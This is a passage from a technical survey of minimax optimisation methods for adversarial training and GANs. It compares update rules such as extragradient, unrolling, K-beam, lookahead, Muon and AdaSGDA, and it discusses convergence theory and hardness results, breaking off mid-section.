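The attacker's best reply is $v=5u/2$, which makes the loss $4.25u^2$, so the minimax point is at the origin. With equal step sizes, the relevant eigenvalues are −1 ± 4i. The negative real part moves the players away from the origin. Extragradient corrects for rotation but not for this outward movement, so it diverges at any step size. Once the attacker's step size is more than twice the defender's, the real part becomes positive and even plain GDA converges if the steps are small enough.

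Choosing the ratio is the difficult part. *Orthogonal Updates for the Win* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that adaptive step sizes do not remove the problem. If each player's step size depends only on that player's past gradients, training can fail unless the initial ratio is right.

### Unrolling and gradient penalties

Unrolling lets the defender take the attacker's future steps into account. The attacker takes $k$ simulated steps of size σ from the current $v$, reaching $v^{(k)}(u)$. The defender then descends $f(u,v^{(k)}(u))$, differentiating through all $k$ steps. This requires storing the intermediate values of every step, so memory grows with $k$.

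Hamm and Mehra replaced one step of unrolling with a penalty on the attacker's gradient, as described earlier. In the game $uv$ that gradient is $u$, so the defender descends

$$uv+\frac{\gamma}{2}u^2.$$

Their published algorithm updates both players from the old positions. If both use step size η, one update is

$$\begin{pmatrix}u_{k+1}\\v_{k+1}\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1-\eta\gamma&-\eta\\ \eta&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}u_k\\v_k\end{pmatrix}.$$

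The determinant of this matrix is

$$(1-\eta\gamma)\cdot 1-(-\eta)\cdot\eta=1-\eta\gamma+\eta^2.$$

When the eigenvalues are complex, the determinant equals their squared magnitude. In their derivation, Hamm and Mehra set γ equal to the attacker's step size (η here). This makes the determinant 1, and the players follow a bounded cycle for step sizes below 2. With γ = 2η the determinant is $1-\eta^2$, and the players converge for step sizes below 1.

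The algorithm cycles because, with γ = η, it reduces to alternating GDA with the attacker moving first. The defender's update is then $u_{k+1}=u_k-\eta(v_k+\eta u_k)$, where the term in brackets is the attacker's next position.

Exact unrolling gives the doubled weight. After one imagined step the attacker is at $v+\eta u$, so the loss is $uv+\eta u^2$ and its derivative with respect to $u$ is $v+2\eta u$. The penalty with $\gamma = \eta$ supplies only one of the two $\eta u$ terms. The other comes from evaluating the defender's ordinary gradient at the attacker's new position, whereas the published algorithm evaluates it at the old one.

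Unrolling more attacker steps speeds up convergence. With $k$ unrolled steps, the determinant becomes $1-(2k-1)\eta^2$. At $\eta = 0.1$, the squared distance eventually shrinks by about 9% per step for $k = 5$, compared with 1% for $k = 1$, but the defender has to compute and differentiate through five attacker steps.

Hamm and Mehra's experiments used 1,000 times the weight from the derivation. If the toy game is representative, this was heavy damping and could help explain the penalty's advantage at a budget of 0.4.

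Other researchers, including Mescheder and colleagues, have stabilised GANs by penalising gradient norms. Penalising each player's own gradient adds damping, but it can also attract players to bad points where the gradient is zero. For example, $u=0$ is the worst choice for a defender with loss $-u^2$, but adding half the squared gradient changes the loss to $-u^2+2u^2=u^2$, which is lowest at $u=0$.

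### Keeping several attackers

Rotation is only one reason why GDA fails. The attacker may also get stuck on a local maximum while a different attack becomes stronger. Consider

$$f(u,v)=uv-(v^2-1)^2.$$

For small $u$, the attacker has two local maxima, near $v=1$ and $v=-1$. The defender's best choice is $u=0$, where the worst-case loss is 0. If the attacker is near $v=1$, the defender lowers $u$. Once $u$ is negative, the attack near $v=-1$ is stronger, but a gradient-following attacker stays near $v=1$ until that local maximum disappears at about $u=-1.54$. By then the worst-case loss is above 1.5. The attacker then moves to the other maximum, and the defender raises $u$ too far in the same way.

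The K-beam method mentioned earlier addresses this with $K$ candidate attackers, $v^1,\dots,v^K$. At each iteration, every candidate takes a gradient step up the loss, and the defender takes a step down the loss from the strongest candidate:

$$v^j\leftarrow v^j+\eta\nabla_v f(u,v^j),\qquad u\leftarrow u-\rho\nabla_u f(u,v^{j^*}),\qquad j^*=\arg\max_j f(u,v^j).$$

If several candidates are almost equally strong, the defender can instead use a random weighted average of their gradients. In the example, two candidates that start near 1 and −1 keep the defender close to zero.

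Besides the convexity assumption mentioned earlier, the convergence proof in *K-Beam Minimax*, by Hamm and Noh, requires the defender's step sizes to shrink at a suitable rate. It also requires that, late in training, every best attack has a candidate close to it and every candidate is close to some local maximum. For a deep classifier, nobody can count the local maxima to choose $K$.

Hamm and Noh first tested the method on six two-variable games, with 100 random starts each. Alternating GDA failed to reach the solution in four of the games, while K-beam with enough candidates reached it in all six. They then trained GANs to reproduce clusters of points. Larger values of $K$ gave faster and more consistent training across ten runs.

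Their other main test trained a digit classifier on labelled MNIST images and unlabelled coloured digits, while an opposing network tried to tell the two sets apart. Some runs failed altogether with one or two candidates, but every run with five or ten reached an error of about 2% on MNIST and 27% on the coloured digits.

In the GAN experiment, the time per iteration grew much more slowly than the number of candidates. Compared with $K$ = 1, each iteration took 1.07 times as long with two candidates, 1.63 times with five and 2.26 times with ten. The networks were small, and the graphics card could process the candidates in parallel. A large classifier may use the card's full capacity with just one candidate, so the time could grow almost in proportion to $K$.

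Storing candidate perturbations also takes memory. At four bytes per value, one perturbation for each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images takes 614 megabytes, so five candidates per image would take 3.1 gigabytes. With attack networks, the trainer would instead store $K$ sets of weights.

### Averaging and lookahead

If the players circle the solution, the average of their positions lies near the centre. Gidel and colleagues consider the uniform average

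$$\bar w_T=\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}w_t.$$

On the game $uv$, averaging works for alternating GDA because its path stays bounded. The average's distance from the solution falls in proportion to 1/(ηT). With η = 0.1 and a start at (1, 0), it is at most about 0.02 after 1,000 steps. Averaging fails for simultaneous GDA because the path spirals outwards too fast for the average to converge.

Averaging needs one extra copy of the weights and no extra gradients. An exponential average, which emphasises recent weights, is more common because early weights are usually poor. The guarantee does not carry over to deep networks, where the average of several sets of weights can have a worse loss than any of them.

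Averaging also leaves training itself unchanged. *Taming GANs with Lookahead-Minmax* (2020) notes that exponential averages improve GAN results but cannot stop the players from diverging. Lookahead feeds the correction back into training. From a saved position $\tilde w$, both players take $k$ ordinary steps to reach $w^{(k)}$, then move only part of the way there:

$$\tilde w\leftarrow\tilde w+a\,(w^{(k)}-\tilde w),\qquad 0<a<1.$$

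The next round starts from the new $\tilde w$. Like averaging, this needs one extra copy of the weights and no extra gradients.

Suppose the players use lookahead with simultaneous GDA on $uv$, with η = 0.1 and $a$ = 0.5. After $k$ = 31 steps, they are almost opposite their starting point and slightly further from the solution, so the point halfway between start and finish is close to the solution. One round cuts the distance to the solution by a factor of about 11, and three rounds, or 93 gradient evaluations per player, cut it more than 1,000-fold. But $k$ has to suit the speed of rotation. With $k$ = 63, the players complete a full turn and the halfway point is further out than the start, so lookahead diverges, as simultaneous GDA does on its own. A deep network has many rotations at different speeds, so no single $k$ can suit them all.

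In the paper's experiments, lookahead made standard gradient methods converge on the bilinear game and worked well with noisy gradients. A GAN trained with lookahead on CIFAR-10 reached a Fréchet inception distance (FID) of 12.19, which was better than the score of BigGAN, a network 30 times as large. FID compares statistics of generated and real images, and lower values are better.

### Orthogonalised updates

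In 2026, researchers began testing a different kind of update on minimax problems. Muon, an optimiser developed for training large networks, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. It accumulates recent gradients in a momentum matrix $M$, whose singular value decomposition is $M=P\Sigma Q^\top$, and replaces $M$ with

$$O=PQ^\top.$$

This keeps the directions in $M$ but gives them all equal strength. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 10 and 0.1 becomes one with entries 1 and 1. A few matrix multiplications approximate the result, so the method needs no extra gradients.

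Orthogonalisation alone does not stop rotation. If each player controls a single number, the orthogonalised update is the sign of the gradient. When the objective is $uv$ and the step size is fixed, the players move around a diamond, and $|u|+|v|$ never falls.

In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), Yan, Huang and colleagues used Muon only for the defender. The attacker ran a fresh ten-step search for each batch, so the experiment tests whether Muon improves the defender's minimisation. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training with a max-norm budget of 8/255, using the best checkpoint from each run. SGD is ordinary stochastic gradient descent, AdamW is a variant of Adam, and the two ViT models are vision transformers.

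| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 45.8% | 39.6% | 43.9% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 44.1% | 42.5% | 46.7% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 41.1% | 42.6% | 46.6% |
| ViT-B | 31.0% | 12.1% | 30.4% |
| ViT-L | 34.3% | 12.9% | 31.8% |

Muon was ahead only on the two WideResNets, which are large convolutional networks. On WideResNet-34-20, training took about as long with Muon (52 hours 29 minutes) as with SGD (51 hours 47 minutes).

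But the SGD baseline looks weak. Robust accuracy under SGD fell as the convolutional networks grew, although larger networks are usually more robust when trained well. Yan and colleagues used an initial learning rate of 1.0 for both optimisers on these networks, which may have suited Muon better. On ImageNet, where the two optimisers had different learning rates, SGD reached 22.2% and Muon 19.0%.

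Yan and colleagues also prove that Muon limits the largest singular value of each layer's weights. With their weight decay of 0.0005, the limit is about 2,000 unless the weights start out larger. This limit is too loose to explain much of the difference in robustness, and they present it as a structural property rather than a robustness guarantee.

*ExGrad* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also changes the defender's step. It computes gradients on clean images, on attacked images, and on attacked images with the network's weights perturbed. It combines the two adversarial gradients and subtracts some of the clean one. On CIFAR-100, this raised clean accuracy by 3.84 percentage points and accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.75. Each update needs three weight gradients, so a fair comparison would give the baseline extra computation.

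### Adaptive step sizes for both players

Zhai and colleagues' method, AdaSGDA, applies orthogonalised updates to both players and adjusts their step sizes automatically. Each player keeps a running total of past squared gradient norms, with a cap on each contribution. Let $m_u$ and $m_v$ be the square roots of these totals, and let $g_u$ and $g_v$ be the current gradient norms, also capped. Apart from a small minimum step, the step sizes are

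$$\alpha=\eta_u\,\frac{g_u}{\max(m_u,m_v)},\qquad \beta=\eta_v\,\frac{g_v}{m_v}.$$

Large attacker gradients therefore slow both players, while large defender gradients slow only the defender. This gives the attacker time to catch up after the weights change. A second version, AdaSGDA-VR, reduces noise by evaluating each minibatch at both the current and previous positions, which doubles the number of gradients to compute.

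The convergence proof assumes that the attacker's problem is strongly concave, so there is a single best attack. In the main experiments, a penalty on the squared size of each perturbation replaces the hard budget. The assumption holds if the penalty is strong enough relative to the curvature of the loss, but it does not hold for ordinary training with a max-norm budget.

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, AdaSGDA reached 89.5% test accuracy and AdaSGDA-VR reached 90.3%, compared with 88.2% for tuned Muon and 87.3% for tuned stochastic GDA. The methods differed more in their sensitivity to the step size. At 100 times the chosen value, AdaSGDA still reached 89.0%, while stochastic GDA fell to 19.6% and Muon to 10.1%, the level of random guessing.

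Zhai and colleagues also removed one component at a time. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.6% without orthogonalisation but only to 80.86% without the adaptive step sizes. Removing the adaptive step sizes mattered more on CIFAR-100, where accuracy fell from 40.3% to 38.7%. They seem to reduce tuning more than they raise the best achievable accuracy.

Zhai and colleagues describe these figures only as test accuracy, so the figures do not measure how well the classifiers resist attack. The evidence on speed is clearer. After 70 minutes of GAN training on CIFAR-10, FID was 66.9 with AdaSGDA-VR, 75.9 with AdaSGDA and 79.2 with Muon. In a language-modelling test, the attacker perturbed the numerical representation of the text. After 70 minutes, the training loss of a 1.3-billion-parameter model was 5.88 with AdaSGDA-VR, 6.02 with AdaSGDA and 6.13 with Muon.

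### Choosing an update rule

| Method | Gradients per step | Extra memory | Tests on trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extragradient | Two per player | One copy of the variables | GANs, robust logistic regression |
| Optimistic | One per player | One old gradient per player | GANs |
| Separate learning rates | One per player | None | GANs, training on perturbed inputs |
| Unrolling, $k$ steps | $k$ for the attacker, plus differentiation through them | Intermediate values of $k$ steps | GANs |
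| Hamm and Mehra's penalty | One per player, plus a second derivative | Intermediate values of one gradient | Small robust classifiers |
| K-beam | $K$ for the attackers, one for the defender | $K-1$ extra attackers | GANs, transfer between datasets |
| Averaging or lookahead | One per player | One copy of the variables | GANs |
| Muon for the defender | One for the defender, plus the attack search | About the same as SGD with momentum | Robust classifiers |
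| AdaSGDA | One per player, or two with noise reduction | Momentum for both players | GANs, training on perturbed inputs |

Of these experiments, only the Muon ones show higher robust accuracy at nearly equal training time, and only on the WideResNets whose baseline is doubtful. Hamm and Mehra's penalty improved some robust classifiers, but they did not compare methods at equal computation. The tests of extragradient, optimistic updates, K-beam, averaging and lookahead described here used toy games, GANs or other tasks, and none measured the robust accuracy of a deep classifier.

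Extragradient and optimistic updates correct for rotation, but standard PGD training has little of it, so a developer using PGD would do better to improve the search for adversarial examples and tune the defender's optimiser. Muon is worth trying on a large convolutional network, provided the developer tunes SGD's learning rate just as carefully for comparison.

If training uses an attack network or saves perturbations across epochs, alternating GDA with separately tuned learning rates is the first method to try. If the players still oscillate, the optimistic update is the correction that needs the least extra computation, and lookahead can be added with little more. Extragradient is worth trying if the optimistic method is unstable at a useful step size. K-beam is for a different problem, where attackers trained from different random starts find very different attacks. Extragradient doubles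 the number of passes and K-beam can multiply the attacker's work by $K$, so a fair test gives plain alternating GDA the same total number of passes as the method it is compared with.

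## What theory guarantees and what it rules out

None of these update rules has a convergence guarantee for deep networks. The convergence proofs assume structure that image classifiers generally lack, such as a concave problem for the attacker. When the attacker's problem has such structure, the number of training steps grows fairly slowly as the required accuracy increases. If the loss is smooth but lacks this structure, the number of steps can grow exponentially.

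### Targets that do not need a saddle point

Let $\Phi(u)=\max_v f(u,v)$ be the defender's worst-case loss at weights $u$. Minimising $\Phi$ globally is intractable in general, because even without an attacker the defender would have to minimise an arbitrary nonconvex function. Ordinary training has the same difficulty, so it aims only for a stationary point, where no small change in the weights reduces the loss at a noticeable rate. The defender can likewise aim for a stationary point of $\Phi$.

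The definition must account for kinks in Φ, which occur where two attacks tie. For example, the slope of $\Phi(u)=|u|$ is 1 at both $u=0.01$ and $u=100$, so it doesn't show that the first point is near the minimum. Theorists therefore use a smoothed version of Φ called the Moreau envelope. Let $L$ be the smoothness constant, which limits how fast the gradient of $f$ can change, and let $p$ be the point that minimises $\Phi(p)+L\|p-u\|^2$ for given weights $u$. The envelope's gradient is $2L(u-p)$, and $u$ is ε-stationary if this gradient has length at most ε. (From here on, ε is the required accuracy, not the perturbation budget.) In the example, with $L=1$ and $u=0.01$, $p$ is 0 and the envelope's gradient is 0.02, which correctly indicates that the minimum is close.

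Many theorems instead target a stationary pair $(u,v)$, where neither player can gain at a noticeable rate by making a small move. A solver can check this from the two players' gradients. But *A sequential smoothing majorant stochastic approximation method for nonconvex–nonconcave minimax problems* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that meeting such conditions does not directly minimise the damage from the attacker's best reply. For example, in the earlier game $f(u,v)=uv-(v^2-1)^2$, the defender's best choice is $u=0$, where the attacker's best replies, $v=1$ and $v=-1$, both give a loss of 0. Neither forms a stationary pair with $u=0$, because the defender's gradient is $v$, which is nonzero at both. The only stationary pair is $(0,0)$, where the loss is −1 and the attacker is at a local minimum.

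Jin and colleagues proposed local minimax points as a target that respects the order of play. At such a point $(u^*,v^*)$, the attack $v^*$ is a local maximum. A small change in the weights also cannot help the defender once the attacker has adjusted to it:

$$f(u^*,v^*)\le\max_{\|v-v^*\|\le h(r)}f(u,v)\quad\text{whenever }\|u-u^*\|\le r.$$

This must hold for every sufficiently small $r$, and the distance $h(r)$ must shrink to zero with $r$. The attacker can therefore adjust the current attack but cannot switch to a distant one.

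If each player controls one number, a stationary pair is a strict local minimax point when

$$f_{vv}<0\quad\text{and}\quad f_{uu}-\frac{f_{uv}^2}{f_{vv}}>0,$$

where the subscripts denote second derivatives. For $f(u,v)=-u^2+5uv-v^2$ these two quantities are −2 and 10.5, so the origin qualifies even though it is not a saddle point. The game $uv-(v^2-1)^2$ has no local minimax point at all. If the attacker stays near $v=1$ the defender gains by lowering $u$, and if the attacker stays near $v=-1$ the defender gains by raising it. The choice $u=0$ is best only because the attacker could jump between the two.

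In 2023, Chae and colleagues posed as an open problem whether any first-order method (one that uses only gradients) converges only to local minimax points. No existing method did, in theory or in practice. They argued that the question matters for GANs because a GAN trained to a maximin solution is likely to produce samples with little variety. GDA with unequal step sizes can reach strict local minimax points, and they reported that extragradient with unequal step sizes can also reach some non-strict ones.

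Hardness results from 2026 show that no method can find local minimax points quickly in every smooth game, because every such point is a stationary pair and finding even a stationary pair can take exponentially many steps. These results leave open the question of where a method eventually ends up, however long it runs.

### Why local solutions can be hard to find

The first such result came from Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*. They considered a smooth function $f$ on a polytope, a region with flat sides, inside the unit cube. The task is to find an allowed pair $(u^*,v^*)$ such that

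$$f(u^*,v^*)<f(u,v^*)+\varepsilon,\qquad f(u^*,v^*)>f(u^*,v)-\varepsilon$$

for every allowed move of length at most $r$ by either player. In other words, neither player can gain ε or more by moving a short distance.

The difficulty depends on $r$. If $f$ changes by at most $G$ per unit of distance and $r$ is below ε/G, every allowed pair is a solution. If $r$ is about as large as the whole region, there may be no solution. For example, if $f(u,v)=(u-v)^2$ and both numbers are between 0 and 1, the defender always wants to match the attacker, while the attacker always wants to move away. When $r$ is this large, deciding whether a solution exists is NP-hard.

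A solution always exists when $r<\sqrt{2\varepsilon/L}$, so the interesting values of $r$ are those below this bound but too large for the problem to be trivial. With $G=L=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the problem is trivial for $r$ below 0.005, and a solution exists for every $r$ below 0.1.

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding this solution is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. Its standard example uses a directed graph in which each node has at most one arrow in and one out. We are given the start of a path, so the path must end somewhere, and we have to find its end or an end of another path. Two short programs compute the next and previous nodes, so we can follow the arrows without storing the graph. But with 100-bit node labels, a path can have about $10^{30}$ nodes, and following a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

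A PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class PPAD, which includes computing Nash equilibria in general games with finitely many choices. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem or proved that none exists.

The paper's second result applies to algorithms that access the game only by querying the loss and its gradient at chosen points. Every such algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of 1/ε, $L$, $G$ and the number of variables $d$, and this result does not depend on that unproved assumption. In ordinary minimisation, by contrast, gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum of a loss with values between −1 and 1 in a number of queries proportional to $L/\varepsilon$.

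The difference comes from how well the loss tracks progress. If both players want to lower the loss, every improving move reduces it, so they cannot return to where they started. In a minimax game, one player's improvement undoes the other's. In the earlier table of two classifiers and two attacks, the error alternates between 10% and 50% forever as the players take turns to respond, so an error of 50% doesn't indicate how many moves they have made. Theorists can construct such a game with a long path hidden in it, where the loss at any point gives little information about where the path leads.

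### Hardness with ordinary perturbation budgets

The 2020 proof did not cover robust training. It relied on joint constraints, under which one player's choice limits the other's options, whereas the perturbation budget in robust training does not depend on the network's weights. The 2024 paper *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* extended the hardness result to bilinear losses, but it also relied on joint constraints.

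Bernasconi and Castiglioni (2026), in *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints*, removed this restriction. They showed that finding a stationary pair is still PPAD-hard when each player chooses a point in a cube independently of the other. A max-norm budget also confines the attacker to a cube.

Earlier proofs had used the joint constraints to keep the players close together, because unwanted gradient terms appeared when they moved apart. Bernasconi and Castiglioni instead used the distance between the players to encode information. Their game represents a circuit, with a group of variables for each wire. A wire has the value 1 if the players' variables for it are far apart and 0 if they are close. At a stationary pair, either every gate of the circuit works correctly, or the players are close together somewhere they should be far apart. The game is built so that any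 stationary pair solves a PPAD-hard problem, either the circuit problem in the first case or a different one in the second.

Three months later, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) proved in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* that the number of queries needed in the same setting is exponential in a power of $d$, even if 1/ε grows only polynomially with $d$. Their construction adds a gate whose behaviour an algorithm can discover only by querying it. The bound applies to GDA, extragradient and nested searches such as PGD training, and it holds even with unlimited computation between queries.

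Even simple games can be hard to solve. In *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026) proved PPAD-hardness for quadratic losses in which each variable appears in at most three terms. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (2026) shows that games in which each player controls a single number are still, in general, at least as hard as finding a point where gradient descent stops. The lower bound on queries is much weaker for these games, because a solver can search two numbers with a fine grid. Deterministic algorithms need a number of queries at least proportional to $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

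### Cycles that contain no solution

An algorithm can also settle into a loop that contains no stationary pair. Ha (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent Is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games*, cites work by Hsieh and colleagues from 2021 for the observation that games often have such limit cycles. We can construct one by adding a small term to the game $uv$:

$$f(u,v)=uv+a\left(\frac{v^2}{2}-\frac{v^4}{4}\right),\qquad a>0.$$

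If the players move continuously along their gradients, the defender's velocity is $-v$ and the attacker's is $u+a(v-v^3)$. The contributions of $uv$ cancel when we work out how the squared distance from the origin changes:

$$\frac{d}{dt}(u^2+v^2)=2a(v^2-v^4).$$

For small $a$ the path is nearly a circle of radius $R$. Averaged around the circle, $v^2$ is $R^2/2$ and $v^4$ is $3R^4/8$, so the distance from the origin stops changing when $R^2=4/3$. Players that start inside this circle move outward, and those that start outside it move inward. The origin is the only stationary pair, and it repels them.

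Extragradient does not reliably prevent cycling. With $a=0.1$ and a step size of 0.01, simultaneous GDA settles into a cycle with a radius of about 1.21, and extragradient into one of about 1.10. A smaller step size brings both radii closer to 1.15. Extragradient reaches the origin only if its step size exceeds about $a$, so the shrinking step sizes that many convergence proofs require would make it cycle again.

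The cycle may also leave the defender with weights that are far from the best if training stops at an arbitrary moment. The worst-case loss is 0.025 at $u=0$, but 2.2 at the ends of the original cycle, where $u$ is about ±1.15.

### How the attacker's problem affects the number of steps

Between these hard games and the well-behaved convex-concave ones, the defender's loss can have any shape as long as the attacker's problem has some structure. Theorists mainly use three assumptions. In a strongly concave problem, the loss curves downward in every attack direction by at least some amount μ, so there is one best attack. In a merely concave problem, the loss may be flat in places. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition allows nonconcave losses but requires

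$$\tfrac12\|\nabla_v f(u,v)\|^2\ge\mu\big(\Phi(u)-f(u,v)\big).$$

The bracket on the right is the additional damage the attacker could still cause. A small gradient therefore means the attack is nearly the best possible, and gradient ascent cannot stall at a poor local maximum. More than one setting of the attacker's variables can be optimal, as can happen with attack networks.

The table shows how the number of gradient computations depends on the accuracy ε and the ratio κ = L/μ. It leaves out constant and logarithmic factors. For minibatches, it gives only the term that dominates when ε is small.

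| Attacker's problem | Exact gradients, lower bound | Exact gradients, best method | Minibatches, lower bound | Minibatches, known methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ |
| Strongly concave | $\sqrt{\kappa}\,\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $\sqrt{\kappa}\,\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $\kappa^{1/3}\varepsilon^{-4}$ | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ times a power of κ |
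| PŁ condition | $\kappa\,\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $\kappa\,\varepsilon^{-2}$ | $\kappa^{1/3}\varepsilon^{-4}$ | $\kappa^2\varepsilon^{-4}$ |
| Concave | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ | $\varepsilon^{-6}$ |
| No assumption | Exponential | No efficient method | Exponential | No efficient method |

Some rows use different measures. The concave row uses the Moreau envelope, the bottom row concerns stationary pairs, and the strongly concave and PŁ rows use the gradient of Φ itself, which exists under those assumptions.

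Wu, Gu and Yang (2026) prove the lower bounds for concave attackers in *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization*. These bounds apply to methods that change a variable only after some gradient has had a nonzero entry for it, as gradient methods normally do. Pan and Li (2026) prove the exact-gradient bound for the PŁ condition in *Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-PŁ Minimax Optimization*. They developed its hard example with the language model GPT-5.5 Pro and checked the proof in Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. The minibatch bound for strongly concave attackers dates from 2021, and *Tight Lower Bounds for Stochastic Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Minimax Optimization* (2026) revisits that case.

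To turn a rate into a number of steps, we can use Ha's result for minibatch GDA with a fixed ratio between the players' step sizes. Under the PŁ condition, the number of steps in the worst case is proportional to

$$\frac{\kappa^2L\Delta}{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{\kappa^4L\Delta s^2}{\varepsilon^4}.$$

Here Δ is how far the worst-case loss starts above its minimum, and $s^2$ is the variance of the gradient noise. With κ = 10, ε = 0.1 and the other quantities equal to 1, the first term is 10,000 and the second is 100 million. At 391 updates per epoch, 100 million steps on CIFAR-10 would take about 256,000 epochs, whereas actual runs take around 100 or fewer. Halving ε would multiply the second term by 16.

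Smoothed-AGDA, a variant of alternating GDA that keeps the defender near a running average of its past positions, needs considerably fewer steps: about a million, or 2,600 epochs, by the same formula-based estimate. These figures ignore unknown constants and describe the hardest games that satisfy the assumptions, so they don't predict how long a particular classifier will take to train. They do show that such guarantees explain little about training runs that finish after 100 epochs.

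Ha also proved that the attacker's step size has to be larger than the defender's by a factor of order κ². With a much smaller ratio, GDA can fail to find a stationary point in some games, even with exact gradients. Near a strict solution, a ratio of order κ is enough, so for κ = 10 the ratio needed there is roughly 10 instead of 100. Larger ratios than necessary don't help, because they slow the defender down.

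### Which assumptions fit a classifier

Ordinary training with a max-norm budget belongs in the bottom row of the table, because a deep network's loss is not concave in the perturbation. Ha's analysis also lets the attacker's variables take any value, so it does not directly cover a hard budget. Replacing the budget with a penalty, as in Zhai and colleagues' experiments, changes the set of attacks the defender trains against.

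The smoothness assumption is also doubtful because ReLU units introduce kinks. Shi and Luo (2026) note in *Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Optimization* that these kinks can violate even the weaker condition usually imposed on nonsmooth losses. Their methods avoid this condition by estimating slopes from loss values alone. For a strongly concave attacker, the number of evaluations in their simplest method grows with the cube of the number of variables, which is a factor of $10^{21}$ for a network with ten million weights.

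*An Efficient Stochastic First-Order Algorithm for Nonconvex–Strongly Concave Minimax Optimization* (Gao and Liu, 2026) relaxes the smoothness assumption differently, letting the gradient change faster where it is already large. It keeps the usual $\varepsilon^{-4}$ rate up to a logarithmic factor, but still requires the attacker's objective to be strongly concave.

Luo and colleagues do not assume concavity. They approximate the attacker by sampling $N$ attacks, and the defender minimises the highest loss among them. If every possible attack lies within a distance β of a sample, the error in the worst-case loss is at most proportional to β. They tighten this bound to one proportional to β² by adding to each sample's loss the increase that one gradient step from that sample is guaranteed to achieve.

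The obstacle is the number of samples. We would need $2^{3072}$ samples, a number with 925 digits, to have one within half the perturbation budget of every possible attack on a CIFAR-10 image, measured on each of its 3,072 values separately. The improved error bound roughly halves the exponent for a given accuracy, but this is still far too many samples. Luo and colleagues tested the method on a toy problem and on robust logistic regression, where it gave lower average worst-case losses than plain sampling.

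### Convex games hidden behind neural networks

*Solving Neural Min-Max Games* obtains a much stronger guarantee by making structural assumptions about both players. It proves that alternating GDA finds an approximate saddle point in games where each player is a two-layer neural network.

Let $p$ be the outputs of the defender's network on its data and $q$ the outputs of the attacker's network. The loss has the form

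$$I_1(p)+p^\top Aq-I_3(q),$$

where $A$ is a fixed matrix and $I_1$ and $I_3$ are strongly convex. If the players could choose $p$ and $q$ directly, this would be an easy convex-concave game. They can change only their networks' weights, however, and the loss is neither convex nor concave in those.

The proof extends the easy structure from the outputs to the weights. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of a player's outputs with respect to its weights. By the chain rule, the gradient for the weights is $J^\top$ times the gradient for the outputs. If the smallest singular value of $J$ is λ, the weight gradient is at least λ times as long as the output gradient. So if a player's weight gradient is nearly zero, its outputs must be nearly optimal against the opponent's current ones, which gives a PŁ condition for each player.

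This fails if λ reaches zero. For example, suppose a player has one weight θ, its output is $p=\theta^3$ and its loss is $(p-1)^2/2$. At θ = 0 the gradient is zero, although the output is 0 and the best output is 1.

Wide networks with suitable random weights start with λ safely above zero, so it remains to show that training does not make λ too small. In ordinary minimisation, theorists can do this by bounding the total length of the gradient steps. This is harder in a game because each player's target moves as the opponent learns. The paper therefore tracks a weighted combination of the two players' distances from optimal play and uses it to bound the length of the path that alternating GDA follows. If this path is too short to reach weights with a small λ, the PŁ condition holds throughout training.

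The number of steps then grows with $(L/\mu)^3\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $L$ and $\mu$ describe the hidden game. Tightening the accuracy from 0.001 to 0.000001 roughly doubles the number of steps, whereas an $\varepsilon^{-4}$ rate would multiply it by a trillion.

The guarantee requires extremely wide networks. The required width is proportional to $\mu^2n^3/d$, up to logarithmic factors, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is the number of values per input. With $\mu = 1$ and the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, $n^3/d$ is about 41 billion, and a first layer with that many hidden units would have 125 trillion weights. The corresponding result for ordinary minimisation requires a width proportional only to $n$.

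This game differs even more from robust training. The theorem uses two separate networks whose outputs are combined in the product $p^\top Aq$. In robust training, the attack passes through the defender's own network, so changing the defender's weights changes how every later layer responds to the perturbation. No fixed matrix $A$ can describe this interaction. Even logistic regression does not fit the theorem. Its loss on an attacked input is $\log(1+\exp(-y\,(w^\top(x+\delta)+b)))$, which is convex in the perturbation $\delta$, so the attacker maximises a convex function instead of a concave one.

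The remaining assumptions are easier to work around. The theorem excludes ReLU units but covers smooth approximations to them. It also requires a loss that is strongly convex in the network's outputs, which cross-entropy satisfies once we add a penalty on large outputs. Extending the theorem to deeper networks would require a new proof.

In a second theorem in the paper, each player chooses inputs, as an adversarial attacker does, but to a separate network with fixed random weights. The theorem shows that alternating GDA reaches an approximate saddle point in about 1/ε steps, up to logarithmic factors. This could help to explain why gradient searches find good inputs to wide random networks, but it does not cover a defender who trains the network under attack.

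### Training against a fixed attack algorithm

Fiez and colleagues took a different route in 2022, by replacing the best possible attacker with one who runs a known smooth algorithm. A real attacker has limited computation and cannot search every perturbation either. If the attacker starts at a fixed $v_0$ and takes $K$ gradient steps, the result is a function $A(u)$ of the defender's weights. The defender then minimises

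$$h(u)=f(u,A(u)).$$

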